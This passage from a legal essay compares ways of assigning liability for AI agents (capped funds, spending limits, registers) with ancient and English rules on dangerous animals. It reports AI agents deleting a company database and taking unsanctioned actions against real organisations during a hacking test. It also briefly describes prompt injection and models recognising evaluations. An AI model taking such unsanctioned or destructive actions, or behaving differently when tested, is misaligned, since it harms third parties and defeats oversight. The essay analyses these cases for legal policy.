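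The European Parliament also considered legal personality, in a resolution adopted by 451 votes to 138 in February 2017 and summarised in its *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). Members suggested that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". They also wanted a compensation fund, partly for damage that insurance did not cover. The resolution only made recommendations to the European Commission and did not change the law. An electronic person would owe damages itself, whereas under a digital peculium the owner owes them, up to the value of the fund set aside for the agent.

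Leibo and colleagues liken the digital peculium to an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until a condition is met, and would accept either registered capital or insurance. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare two ways of assigning responsibility for an agent's actions. Lawmakers could require every agent to have a registered person or company that is accountable for everything it does. But few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and users increasingly give agents instructions as open-ended as "go make $1 million". The alternative is to make the agent a legal person with assets that a court can seize. At present an agent could not hold those assets alone, because it cannot use ordinary financial services without a legal sponsor, according to *The Agent Economy* (2026).

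Heine and Quintavalla think enthusiasts for the peculium overlook the other Roman remedies, and they want several rules to coexist. An owner would be fully liable when the agent does the job it was appointed to do, so the supplier in the purchasing-agent case could claim in full, as under Roman law. A fund would limit liability for more independent ventures, and insurance could compensate people who have no contract with the owner.

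They also argue that whether to start with capped or unlimited liability is a political choice. A cap lets owners try out new technology without risking bankruptcy, while unlimited liability puts the people who deal with the owners first.

### Spending limits, funds and caps

A spending limit restricts what an agent may do, a fund ensures that money is available for claims, and a cap restricts what the owner owes. An owner can have any one of these without the other two, though people often confuse them.

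eBay's automatic bidding has a simple spending limit: it raises a bidder's offer up to a maximum that the bidder has chosen. Arbel and colleagues describe a more detailed design, in which an agent issues digital tokens to its copies. One token might allow purchases of up to 100 dollars, and another might allow a copy to inspect network settings but not change them. A seller's software checks the token before it accepts an order.

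Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to online shopping. For example, a user can sign a digital mandate that lets an agent buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, subject to conditions such as a maximum price. The agent presents the mandate when it pays, so the seller has evidence that the user authorised the purchase. The mandate does not set money aside for claims or cap what the user owes if the agent causes some other loss. A spending limit also would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a database without making a purchase.

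The table applies each device to the purchasing agent example, in which the supplier is owed 30,000 euros and the stranger 200,000. It is based on the assumptions that a cap covers both claims together and that a supplier who can see a 10,000-euro spending limit will not accept a larger order.

| Device | Most the firm owes (euros) | Money set aside for claims (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit of 10,000 | 210,000 | 0 |
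| Fund of 10,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 |
| Cap of 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Fund and cap of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A spending limit that the supplier cannot see may not protect the firm. Hadfield and Koh note that under ordinary agency law, a principal is liable for acts within an agent's apparent authority as well as its actual authority. A supplier with good reason to think the agent was authorized to order 30,000 euros' worth of goods might therefore be able to claim the full price from the firm.

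The digital peculium, shown in the last row, combines a fund with a cap on the firm's liability. A fund alone would give both victims more protection than they have now, because it would guarantee them some money without reducing what the firm owes. The cap needs a justification because it does reduce what the firm owes.

### The argument for the cap

Supporters of the cap assume that people who deal with the agent can see the fund and can therefore charge for the risk or refuse the deal. They also assume that owners will give agents more work if they know the most they can lose. If these assumptions are true, trade should grow.

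Roman creditors had no register to consult, and Katz asks in a note how anyone trading with a slave could have known the size of the fund or the claims already pending against it. Modern technology makes part of this checking easy. Arbel and colleagues explain that a seller could check an agent's signature against a public registry in milliseconds, much as a browser verifies a website. Blycha and colleagues argue that the law cannot govern agents in practice unless such facts are available to a machine at the time of each act.

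The free balance is harder to display than the owner's identity because it changes with every deal. Katz suggests releasing the money reserved for a deal when both sides confirm that they are satisfied, or when the time limit for suing has passed. Suppose an agent orders 1,000 euros' worth of goods a day and the register reserves the full price each time. If the two sides take 30 days to confirm, the agent needs a fund of 30,000 euros. If they never confirm, and each reservation lasts for the six years that English law allows for an ordinary contract claim, the agent needs about 2.2 million euros. Few owners would tie up that much money to avoid liability for orders of 1,000 euros.

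A supplier who can see the fund's balance can price the risk of non-payment. Let G be the bill, F the free balance and p the chance that the firm fails to pay and the supplier has to rely on the fund. To break even, the supplier must raise the price by p(G − F)/(1 − p). For a bill of 30,000 euros, a free balance of 10,000 euros and a 2 per cent chance of non-payment, the increase is about 408 euros. If other suppliers have already reserved 8,000 euros of that balance, only 2,000 euros is free and the increase is about 571 euros. A supplier who did not know about those reservations would charge too little and lose money on average.

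The supplier could also demand payment on delivery or decline the order. These options are less realistic for a small supplier that depends on one large customer, because that customer can insist on ordering through a thinly funded agent.

The claim that a cap will increase delegation has the least evidence behind it. Arbel and colleagues note that limited liability for ordinary companies is thought to encourage entrepreneurship, and they expect it to encourage owners to adopt their scheme too. Roman history offers only weak support. Heine and Quintavalla explain that the praetors made masters liable because outsiders were reluctant to trade with slaves whose masters owed nothing. Roman law addressed the problem of owners owing too little, whereas a firm that uses an agent to buy goods today can expect to owe the full price.

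Companies such as PocketOS have also used agents without any special cap on liability. The shareholders of a limited company already risk no more than they invested, so the added protection from a digital peculium would go to the company's other assets. If the firm in the example has 50,000 euros in total, its creditors can take at most 10,000 euros with the fund, instead of the full 50,000.

### The person who never agreed

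The stranger had no reason to check the register before the accident and no deal to refuse. More trade can leave people in that position worse off. Suppose an agent earns its owner 1,000 euros a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 200,000 euros of damage to an outsider. The expected damage is 2,000 euros a year, so a fully liable owner would not use the agent. With a cap of 10,000 euros, the owner expects to pay only 100 euros a year and gains 900 by using it. The owner and the potential victims together are, on average, 1,000 euros a year worse off.

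Katz lets suppliers reserve money in the fund, which could leave a stranger harmed by the agent with even less than the cap suggests. If suppliers have reserved all 10,000 euros, nothing is left for the stranger, who never had the chance to agree on a maximum exposure as a party to a contract can. Katz concentrates on commercial liability, such as liability under a contract, and his exception for dangerous goods would cover only some accidents.

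Lawmakers could avoid this by capping only contract claims. The supplier, who could see the fund and price the risk, could recover only from the fund, while the stranger could also pursue the firm for any loss the fund didn't cover.

### An agent with nothing to pay

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) warns that legal personality for AI could help people escape liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, but this would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing (he cites a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant). He adds that engineers and developers could build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it.

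Supporters of a fund can reply that they require the money first. Katz grants limited liability only to owners who provide a fund, and Hadfield and Koh write that a system of legal personality would have to require agents to hold assets that courts can seize. These conditions rule out an agent that owns nothing, but one that owns very little leaves the people it harms almost as badly off. A fund of 10,000 euros would cover 5 per cent of the stranger's damage, even if no one else made a claim. Chesterman prefers to require financial security for potential harms while keeping people and companies accountable.

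### One owner, many small funds

An owner could also reduce the fund available to each victim by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose the firm replaces its purchasing agent with ten agents, each with a fund of 1,000 euros. The firm still sets aside 10,000 euros in total, but the stranger can claim only from the 1,000 euros attached to the agent that did the damage.

Arbel and colleagues consider this problem for their proposed "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. They expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage owners from creating too many. They also think extra entities would hinder a business's operations, and note that the telephone company AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The AT&T comparison is not very reassuring, because software could handle much of the paperwork that makes a subsidiary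 costly to run.

If an owner does divide a business in this way, Arbel and colleagues would rely on courts to pierce the corporate veil, which means holding the owners of an underfunded company personally liable. One case that Arbel and colleagues cite shows that courts may refuse to do this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi had injured a pedestrian in New York. Carlton had divided his taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable. The judges said that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

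A fixed minimum for each agent would make splitting expensive, since ten agents at 10,000 euros each would require 100,000 euros. But the firm might then register all its software as a single agent, leaving the victims of a hundred running instances to share one fund. A single A-corp can cover any number of AI systems, even ones built on different companies' models. The minimum would therefore have to depend on how much work the agents do and how dangerous that work is, rather than on how many agents the owner registers. Courts could also treat agents that one owner uses in the same business as one agent with one fund.

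### Emptying the fund before judgment

Katz asks what prevented a Roman master from reclaiming the money between the start of a lawsuit and judgment. The rule against withdrawals in bad faith only partly prevented this. Katz's scheme goes further because an outside institution backs the fund and the register shows which part of it is reserved.

Reservations protect suppliers better than accident victims. An owner who learns that an agent has caused damage could withdraw the unreserved money before the victim knows whom to sue. A waiting period for withdrawals would help. Arbel and colleagues cite existing American rules on transfers made to evade creditors, which courts could also use to reverse the withdrawal.

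The agent may also spend the fund that backs its debts. Katz imagines an agent that starts to overpay wildly because of a programming error. If it pays from that fund, the money will be running out just as suppliers begin to claim on it. The purchasing agent has this weakness because it controls its own fund. Holding the money in escrow would prevent this, but the firm would then have to provide separate money for buying stock.

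### Who decides how much is enough

Katz wants the market to price the risk. A supplier who thinks 10,000 euros is too little can ask the firm for more. Katz expects a financial institution to demand the whole fund as a deposit at first. As the risks of a particular agent became clearer, the institution could accept an annual fee in place of part of the deposit, as an insurer would.

Nobody bargains on the stranger's behalf, so a legislature or regulator would have to set any minimum meant to cover accidents. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an institution deciding whether to let an AI agent trade in its own right should consider whether the agent has the money to pay for damage that it, or agents descended from it, may cause. If the stranger's accident was a realistic possibility, 10,000 euros would be far too little. Compulsory insurance might cover the rest without requiring the owner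 to lock up 200,000 euros.

### Would an ordinary company do?

The firm could get most of the benefits of a digital peculium under existing law by forming a subsidiary, giving it 10,000 euros and having it run the agent. The supplier would contract with the subsidiary and could normally claim only against the subsidiary's assets. The firm's own creditors could not take that money ahead of the supplier, a protection the Roman fund seems to have lacked. If AI systems need any such structure, Chesterman prefers corporate ones like this, with transparent limits on liability and the same rules as other companies.

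Katz argues that his fund would be much simpler than a company. It would need no separate accounts or rules of corporate governance, and all income and spending would belong to its single owner. But a court would need some record of the fund's dealings to tell whether the owner had improperly taken money from it, so a workable version might need accounts after all.

The A-corp differs from an ordinary company in ways that would help the supplier. Its owners would be public, whereas many American states let the owners of a limited liability company stay anonymous. Any act an AI system signs with the A-corp's digital credentials would also bind the A-corp, which could not argue later that the system had exceeded its authority. If an agent overpaid because of a programming error, the A-corp could not use the error to escape the contract, although its assets would limit what the supplier could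 recover.

Ordinary company law does not provide a live record of uncommitted funds, and it often requires very little capital. An English private company can start with one pound of capital. Lawmakers could add a register and a minimum fund for companies that run agents without creating a new kind of legal person.

A subsidiary would pay the stranger at most 10,000 euros, the same as a digital peculium of that size. Arbel and colleagues note that a person who negligently creates a harmful AI system stays liable even if the system acts through a company. To recover the other 190,000 euros, the stranger would have to prove that someone at the firm or the developer had been negligent, or persuade a court to disregard the subsidiary.

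## Liability that depends on known danger, from goring oxen to AI models

The cap in a digital peculium stays the same whatever the owner knew about the agent. Laws on animals have more often made liability depend on what the owner knew, with little or no liability if the animal had never seemed dangerous and much more if the owner knew that it was. English and American lawyers call this knowledge scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly". The oldest surviving rules of this kind are about oxen.

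### Warned owners in Mesopotamia and the Bible

Eshnunna was a kingdom east of the Tigris that Hammurabi of Babylon defeated in the eighteenth century BC. Under section 53 of its laws, when one ox gored another to death, the two owners divided the price of the live ox and the carcass of the dead one. Sections 54 and 55 cover an ox that killed a person. If the authorities had told the owner that his ox habitually gored, and he had not made it safe, he owed 40 shekels of silver for a free man and 15 for a slave. Scholars are unsure what the verb translated here as "made it safe" means. *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (1966) infers its meaning from similar rules in other codes, under which a careful owner screened the ox's horns, tied it up or kept it in.

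Under sections 250 to 252 of Hammurabi's code, if an ox killed a man while walking along the street, his family had no claim. But an owner who had ignored an official warning about his ox owed 30 shekels for a free man. For a slave, he owed a third of a mina, or 20 shekels, according to the translation on the website Intertextual Bible.

Exodus 21 has the same pattern with harsher penalties. If an ox killed someone, the community stoned it and could not eat its meat, but the owner faced no other penalty. An owner who had been warned and failed to restrain the ox could be put to death unless he paid a ransom. If the victim was a slave, he owed the slave's master 30 shekels. *The Goring Ox Again* (1974) points out that the ox had to die whatever the victim's status. Stoning the ox destroyed the one asset that a Roman owner would have surrendered.

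When one ox killed another, Exodus 21:35 required the same equal division as Eshnunna's law. But if the owner already knew that his ox gored, he had to give "ox for ox" and kept the carcass.

Equal division splits the loss evenly only if the two animals were worth the same. Suppose the dead ox was worth 200 and its carcass is worthless. If the ox that killed it is also worth 200, each owner ends up with 100. If the surviving ox is worth 100, the dead ox's owner gets only 50, and if it is worth 600, the dead ox's owner gets 300 for an animal worth 200.

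### Half the damage or all of it

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around AD 200, replaced equal division with a fixed share of the damage. An ox with no record of goring was called tam, or harmless. If it gored, its owner owed half the damage, paid only from the value of the ox itself. After repeated goring and a formal warning to the owner, the ox became mu'ad. Its owner then owed the whole damage and had to pay from the best of his property. The rule appears in *Mishnat Bava Kama* on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts.

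For damage D caused by an ox worth V, the owner lost min(D/2, V) if the ox was tam and D if it was mu'ad. In the Mishnah's example, an ox worth 100 zuz (silver coins) kills an ox worth 200, and the carcass is worthless. If the killer was tam, the dead ox's owner is owed half the damage, or 100, so he takes the killer. If it was mu'ad, he receives 200. The table compares these rules with the Roman one, which let the owner choose between paying and surrendering the animal, and adds a case in which the killer is worth more.

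| Rule | Victim receives if the killer is worth 100 | Victim receives if the killer is worth 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division (Eshnunna 53, Exodus 21:35) | 50 | 200 |
| Tam ox | 100 | 100 |
| Roman surrender or payment | 100 | 200 |
| Mu'ad ox | 200 | 200 |

A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Bava Kamma.1.3* explains that the half payment counted as a fine and not as restitution. In Jewish law, a person who confessed to something punishable by a fine did not have to pay it, so the owner of a tam ox who came forward before any witnesses did could owe nothing.

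According to the notes to *The Babylonian Talmud*, the owner paid half the damages for each of the first three gorings and full damages only for later ones, once he had been warned. Rabbi Judah and Rabbi Meir disagreed about when an ox's status changed. Rabbi Judah required testimony of goring on three different days, and considered the ox tam again after it had refrained for three days. Rabbi Meir counted three gorings even if they happened on the same day, but considered the ox tam again only when children could handle it without being gored.

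An ox's record also counted only for the kind of danger it had already shown. An ox that was mu'ad for attacking people was still tam for attacking cattle. Rabbi Judah even accepted that an ox could be mu'ad on the Sabbath and tam on weekdays, so its owner would owe full damages on the Sabbath and half on other days.

If the ox belonged to a child, the court appointed a guardian to receive the warnings. Rabbi Meir held that the ox became tam again when the child grew up and took charge of it, which tied the ox's record to the person who had received the warnings. Rabbi Jose held that the ox's status did not change, so the record stayed with the animal.

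Some dangers required no warning. Any animal was mu'ad from the start for eating food it liked and for breaking things as it walked. The wolf, lion, bear, leopard, panther and snake were always mu'ad, though Rabbi Eliezer made an exception for tame ones other than snakes.

### Pauperies and the escaped bear

Roman lawyers used pauperies for damage that a domestic animal did, without human fault, by acting against the usual nature of its kind. Title 1 of book 9 of the Digest, in Scott's translation, gives the owner the same choice as in a noxal action. Ulpian argues that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason.

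Much of the title separates pauperies from harm for which a person was to blame. If a horse kicked because someone had hurt it, that person was liable. If it kicked someone who was patting it, the victim could sue its owner for pauperies. If an animal shed its load because the driver had overloaded it or the ground was uneven, the claim was for wrongful injury instead. A man whose dog broke loose was himself liable if someone else could have held it more securely, or if he should not have taken it along that route.

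Ulpian's examples of pauperies include a horse that habitually kicked and an ox that habitually butted. A rabbi would have asked whether the owner had been warned about them. Under this title of the Digest, the Roman owner did not have to pay more because he knew of the habit, although he might face a separate claim if he had handled the animal carelessly.

*The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* quotes an inscription from ancient Crete under which a man whose animal was harmed by another man's animal could choose to take the animal that did it or claim the value of his loss. He first had to produce his injured or dead animal, or at least show it to the other owner.

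Roman and Jewish law also differed about what an injured person could claim. Gaius let a free man claim the cost of his treatment and the work he had missed, but nothing for disfigurement, because a free body has no price. Under the code of the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides (Sefaria, *Mishneh Torah, Damages to Property.7.11*), an animal's owner owed half the damage if the animal was tam and all of it if it was mu'ad. The owner owed nothing for pain, treatment, lost time or humiliation, which were payable only when a person caused the injury.

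The law of pauperies covered harm that an animal did against its nature, so it did not apply to wild beasts such as bears, which are naturally savage. Ulpian adds that an owner whose bear escaped had ceased to own it and could not be sued for what it did next. He was therefore better off than the owner of a cow that butted a neighbour. The bear's victim could kill it and keep the carcass but had no one to claim against.

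The aediles, whose edict also governed slave sales, filled part of this gap. They forbade keeping a dog or various wild animals where people commonly passed, in a way that could hurt someone. According to the translation in *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws*, the keeper owed 200 solidi if a free person died, whatever the judge thought fair if one was hurt, and double the damage for anything else.

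The South African lawyer Patrick Bracher explains that the victim did not have to prove negligence, and that the person in charge of the animal was liable even without owning it. He gives the example of a sculptor attacked by a leopard that had escaped from a nearby cage. Because liability under the edict depended on where someone kept a dangerous animal, a keeper could not avoid it by claiming that his leopard had always been gentle.

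### English and American rules

King Alfred's laws made a dog's owner pay more each time it attacked someone. He owed 6 shillings the first time the dog tore or bit a man. If he went on feeding it, he owed 12 for the second offence, 30 for the third, and full compensation for any injuries it caused after that. He still had to pay if the dog had run away, whereas a Roman owner could escape liability if the animal died before the parties joined issue.

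English judges later reduced this scale to two steps. In *May v Burdett* (1846), a monkey had bitten Sophia May, and its owner objected that she had not accused him of negligence. The court held that she did not need to, because anyone who kept an animal knowing that it attacked people was liable for the harm it did, however carefully he kept it.

Judges presumed that owners of wild animals knew the animals were dangerous. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, gives the example of a pet wolf called Fang that kills a neighbour's chickens. Fang's owner must pay even if the wolf had always been tame. If Fang were a Chihuahua, the neighbour would generally have to show that the owner knew of its dangerous tendencies.

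Liability depended more on an animal's species than on its individual temperament. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which injured a woman in a nearby booth. The judge considered this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but he still held the circus strictly liable because the law classed elephants as dangerous.

English courts applied similar reasoning to things other than animals. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints, mill owners built a reservoir over disused mine shafts, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords approved the principle that someone who brings a thing onto his land, knowing it will do harm if it escapes, must pay for the damage it causes if it does. The principle covered "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches".

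Parliament replaced the common-law rules on dangerous animals with the Animals Act 1971, which still applies in England and Wales. A species is dangerous if people in the British Isles do not commonly domesticate it and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is strictly liable for damage it causes. A keeper whose animal escapes remains its keeper until someone else takes it over, so the Act also deals with the Roman problem of the escaped bear.

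For any other species, the victim must show three things. First, the animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe. Second, that likelihood came from a characteristic that is abnormal for the species, or normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances. Third, the keeper knew of the characteristic. If an employee in charge of the animal knew, the law treats the keeper as knowing too.

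*Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) concerned the second condition, and the House of Lords held by three to two that a keeper can be liable for harm done by an ordinary animal. Something frightened the Henleys' horses at night, and they broke out of their field and ran on to a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured its driver. The Henleys had not been negligent, and any horse may bolt if something frightens it badly enough. They were still liable because bolting in a panic was normal for horses only in particular circumstances, and they knew that horses did it.

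American law draws a similar distinction, which the American Law Institute summarises in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable if he knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind. "Reason to know" covers an owner who had the relevant facts but drew no conclusion from them.

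Many states have dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites. California's statute makes the owner liable to anyone bitten while in a public place or lawfully on private property, even if the dog had never been vicious before. England had removed the requirement in 1865 for dogs that attacked sheep and cattle. Under these statutes, victims don't have to prove what the owner knew, which is often hard to do.

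### Treating AI systems like animals

Scherer suggests courts could treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, as wild animals, and apply the rule for domestic animals to systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record. Nichols, in the *William & Mary Business Law Review*, prefers the rules on dogs, which would let businesses foresee their liability and give courts established precedent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers the Animals Act but finds it difficult to apply to an agent with no bad record.

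Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, thinks the comparison with animals adds little. An AI system cannot pay damages, so a person must, whether a court likens the system to a dog or to a product. She would therefore treat the system as an agent and hold the person who controls it strictly liable. Her argument shows that someone must answer for the AI, but not that this person should owe the same amount whether or not they had been warned.

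If the purchasing agent from the invented case were an ox, the firm would owe the stranger 5,000 euros while the ox was tam, because the payment is capped at the agent's value, which is far less than half of the 200,000 euros in damage. Once the ox was mu'ad, the firm would owe all 200,000 euros.

The Roman exclusions suit agents well. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider can hide instructions in a web page or an email so that an agent that reads them acts against its user. The outsider is like the man who hurt the horse. PocketOS's stray token resembles the overloaded cart because a person had created the danger, and an ordinary fault claim could cover the harm.

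In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare abandoned AI-driven robots with the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Florida Everglades. In both cases, the victim may have nobody to sue. The English rule that a keeper remains liable after an animal escapes would help only if the victim could find the last keeper. Stone and Stone discuss tagging individual machines and licensing the people who possess risky ones.

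### Model, version or copy

An individual ox belongs to a breed and a species, and a configured agent might similarly be classed by the model version it runs on and by that model's family. The 1971 Act counts sub-species and varieties as species, so a court that borrowed its rules could compare an agent with others running on the same version rather than with AI systems in general.

The comparison between oxen and AI agents fails for copies of the same agent. Oxen of the same breed differ in temperament, so when one gores, its owner learns little about the others. But agents with the same weights, instructions and tools have the same tendencies, even if chance and circumstances lead them to act differently, so what one does is evidence about all of them.

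Configuration still matters, since OpenAI's research prototype was far less dangerous when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Rabbi Judah's ox that gored only on the Sabbath is therefore a better analogy than the wolf, which is always mu'ad. A useful record would include what a model did, which tools it had and what instructions it was under.

Training can leave a danger that appears only in some settings. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy whenever it makes a mess indoors. The puppy may learn only to avoid the living room, and its owner will not find out until it gets into the bedroom. Similarly, an owner who has tested an agent in one setting may be wrong about how it will behave in another.

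### When one copy causes harm

Suppose 1,000 firms run identical copies of the purchasing agent, and each copy eventually does 200,000 euros of damage to a stranger. If each firm has its own record, every agent is still tam when it causes the damage, so the firms pay 5,000 euros each, or 5 million in total, towards losses of 200 million. If all the copies share one record and the full rate applies after the third accident, the first three firms pay 15,000 euros in total and the other 997 pay 199.4 million.

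The shared record reflects the danger more accurately, but it is fair only if the other firms hear about the accidents in time to act. The ox's owner in Hammurabi's code had an official warning. A firm whose agent harms a stranger may tell nobody, or only the developer. The developer can collect reports from all its customers, so it will often know of a danger long before a particular deployer does. The 1971 Act treats an employee's knowledge as the keeper's, but not a supplier's. Lawmakers could require developers to pass reports on to deployers, and make a deployer fully liable from the time it receives a warning.

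Anysphere, for instance, clearly knew about the Cursor bug, because one of its team members had publicly acknowledged it before the PocketOS deletion. It is much less clear whether a customer who had never read that acknowledgement should count as warned.

Knowledge of an accident elsewhere is also weaker evidence if the accident happened under unusual conditions. *Incident Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the UK government, describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a hacking test in July 2026. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its technical paper, which reports 19 instances of such action in 122 attempts and no known harm. In the most serious instance, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account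 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as part of an attempted attack through an open-source project.

A deployer that gives Mythos 5 open internet access and removes the same filters has been warned of the danger. One that keeps the filters could argue, like the owner of the Sabbath ox, that the record covers different circumstances. That argument should fail if the deployer knew users could easily get around the filters.

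Identical copies also make it harder to prove which copy caused the harm. Under the Mishnah, if two men's oxen chased a third ox and witnesses could not tell which of them injured it, neither owner paid. If both oxen belonged to one man and were tam, he paid from the body of the less valuable one. Under the rule for two owners, two firms whose agents had access to the same system would escape liability unless their logs showed which agent had acted.

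### Updates and clean records

A developer can replace a model overnight, whereas an ox changes slowly. If every new version started out as tam, developers could clear a bad record by releasing a new version, and deployers would lose the benefit of a good record with each release.

A newer version of a model can be worse in the same respect that gave its predecessor a bad name. In August 2026, while testing its upcoming Astra model, OpenAI wrote that Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. This was a fair point about the attack, but it did not show that the new model was safer. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models.

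The two rabbis' tests for restoring an ox's status correspond to two ways of clearing a model. Rabbi Judah required three days without goring. Three days without harm provide far more evidence about a model that runs millions of times a day than about an ox, but only about the situations that arose on those days. Rabbi Meir's was closer to a deliberate test, because the children had to handle the ox.

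Neither test is reliable if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's safety tests, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It says readers should weigh the results alongside evidence that the model can sometimes recognise an evaluation. The rabbis did not have to consider whether an ox behaved well around children only because it recognised a test.

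A model's bad record should carry over to the next version until the developer shows that the particular tendency has gone. The developer can run the old and new models in the conditions that produced the harm, while a stranger injured by the new version has access to neither. The same reasoning favours Rabbi Jose over Rabbi Meir when a different deployer takes over an unchanged agent, so a bad record should survive the transfer, provided the new deployer could have found out about it.

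### Test results as warnings

A published test can warn far more people of a danger than a single accident can, and it can do so before anyone is harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with safeguards disabled, could compromise a well-defended simulated company network without human help.

A result of this kind shows what a model can do, not what it tends to do unprompted. The 1971 Act allows for both, since its first condition is met if an animal was likely to cause the damage or if any damage it caused was likely to be severe. A test of ability is relevant to severity, but to show that an agent was likely to attack someone unprompted, a victim would need evidence about its behaviour, such as AISI's simulations of September 2026.

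Who received the warning also matters. After the December results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That advice went to possible victims, whereas a warning under Hammurabi's code went to the owner, who could tie up the ox. If a general announcement counted as notice to everyone, a deployer might argue that the victim had been warned too and should have taken better precautions.

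OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra met the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework, so it could hardly claim later that it did not know the model could cause severe damage. But if a small firm uses the model to order stock and has never seen the technical report, the report does not count against the firm under a rule that requires actual knowledge. Under the American "reason to know" standard, the answer would depend on whether facts the firm already had, such as a notice from its supplier, pointed to the danger.

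### The owner who prefers not to know

A rule that increases owners' liability when they know of a danger gives them a reason not to look for it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the purchasing agent has a serious fault, and a faulty agent has a 20 per cent chance of doing 200,000 euros of damage during the year. A test that would find the fault costs 500 euros, and a repair costs 3,000. On average, testing the agent and repairing it if necessary costs 800 euros and prevents 4,000 euros of damage.

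If the firm does not test, it owes at most 5,000 euros after an accident, so its expected liability is 100 euros. Testing would cost it 700 euros more than that. If it tested, found the fault and did nothing, its expected liability would rise to 40,000 euros. The firm therefore saves money by not testing, even though the test's benefit to the firm and its potential victims together is well above its cost.

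Developers and deployers of AI agents can avoid learning of a danger more easily than ancient ox owners could. Neighbours saw the ox gore, and the authorities warned its owner. Much of the evidence about an AI agent is in logs that only the deployer or developer can read, and they can decide which tests to run and how long to keep the results.

A court could weaken the incentive without abandoning the knowledge rule by treating an owner as knowing whatever a reasonable test would have revealed. The firm would then face an expected liability of 4,000 euros if it skipped the test, and would pay 800 euros to avoid that liability. However, the victim would have to prove which test a reasonable firm would have run and what the test would have found, which is also a difficulty in ordinary negligence claims.

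Krook proposes that criminal law hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if a particular user did not know about them. This would not help when the only evidence of a risk is in the developer's private tests.

Under the Jewish rule on confession, an owner who admitted that his tam ox had gored could escape the fine. A similar rule might persuade firms to report early accidents that would warn everyone else. But the first victims would bear the whole loss, and the rule would encourage firms to disclose harm after it happened, not to test for danger beforehand.

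### A class that needs no warning

The other reply to the objection is to put dangerous AI systems in a "wild" class, for which liability doesn't depend on what the owner knew. In the example, the firm would face an expected liability of 4,000 euros without the test, so it would pay for the test. This rule would also give it no reason to hide the results.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) supplies an argument for such a class, although it discusses negligence. If a kind of model is known for erratic behaviour, then erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, even though developers often cannot predict what a model will do. The paper relies on *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which a young man was cleaning a machine with petrol in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have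 foreseen the rat, but an explosion was an obvious danger of using petrol near a flame, so his employer was liable.

Some courts have refused to hold owners of machines strictly liable, as they would owners of wild animals. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a paper company's steam boiler exploded and flew through a neighbour's buildings. New York's highest court declined to follow *Rylands* and required proof of negligence, reasoning that the needs of business and society limit a landowner's right to be left undisturbed. Supporters of AI could make the same argument, since many firms now depend on the technology.

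A wild class also includes harmless individuals, like the circus elephant. An agent that never does harm creates no liability, but its owner would still have to insure against the possibility, and an insurer that could not tell safe agents from dangerous ones would charge them all the same premium. Rabbi Eliezer's exception for tame animals suggests one solution. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a proposal under which government certification would protect compliant companies from most litigation, while uncertified AI would carry strict liability. Certification would serve the same purpose as taming and give companies a reason to submit to tests. If the test missed a danger, the victim of a certified system would bear much of the loss.

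The hardest part is defining the class. The first half of the English test, whether people commonly domesticate the species, has no obvious equivalent for software that millions of people use. The second half, severity, is more useful. Lawmakers could set a threshold for a model's ability, but then an agent that only summarised documents would count as wild if it ran on a powerful model. They could instead list the permissions that put an agent in the class, such as running code, deleting data or spending money, and a deployer could check the list before switching the agent on. PocketOS's agent would have been in the class because it could run commands and had found a token with full powers, even though nobody meant it to use the token. The purchasing agent would be in the class only if the list included spending money. Otherwise, if the agent had a clean record, the stranger would receive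 5,000 euros under the rule for a tam ox instead of 200,000.

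## What the old rules assumed about the agent's mind

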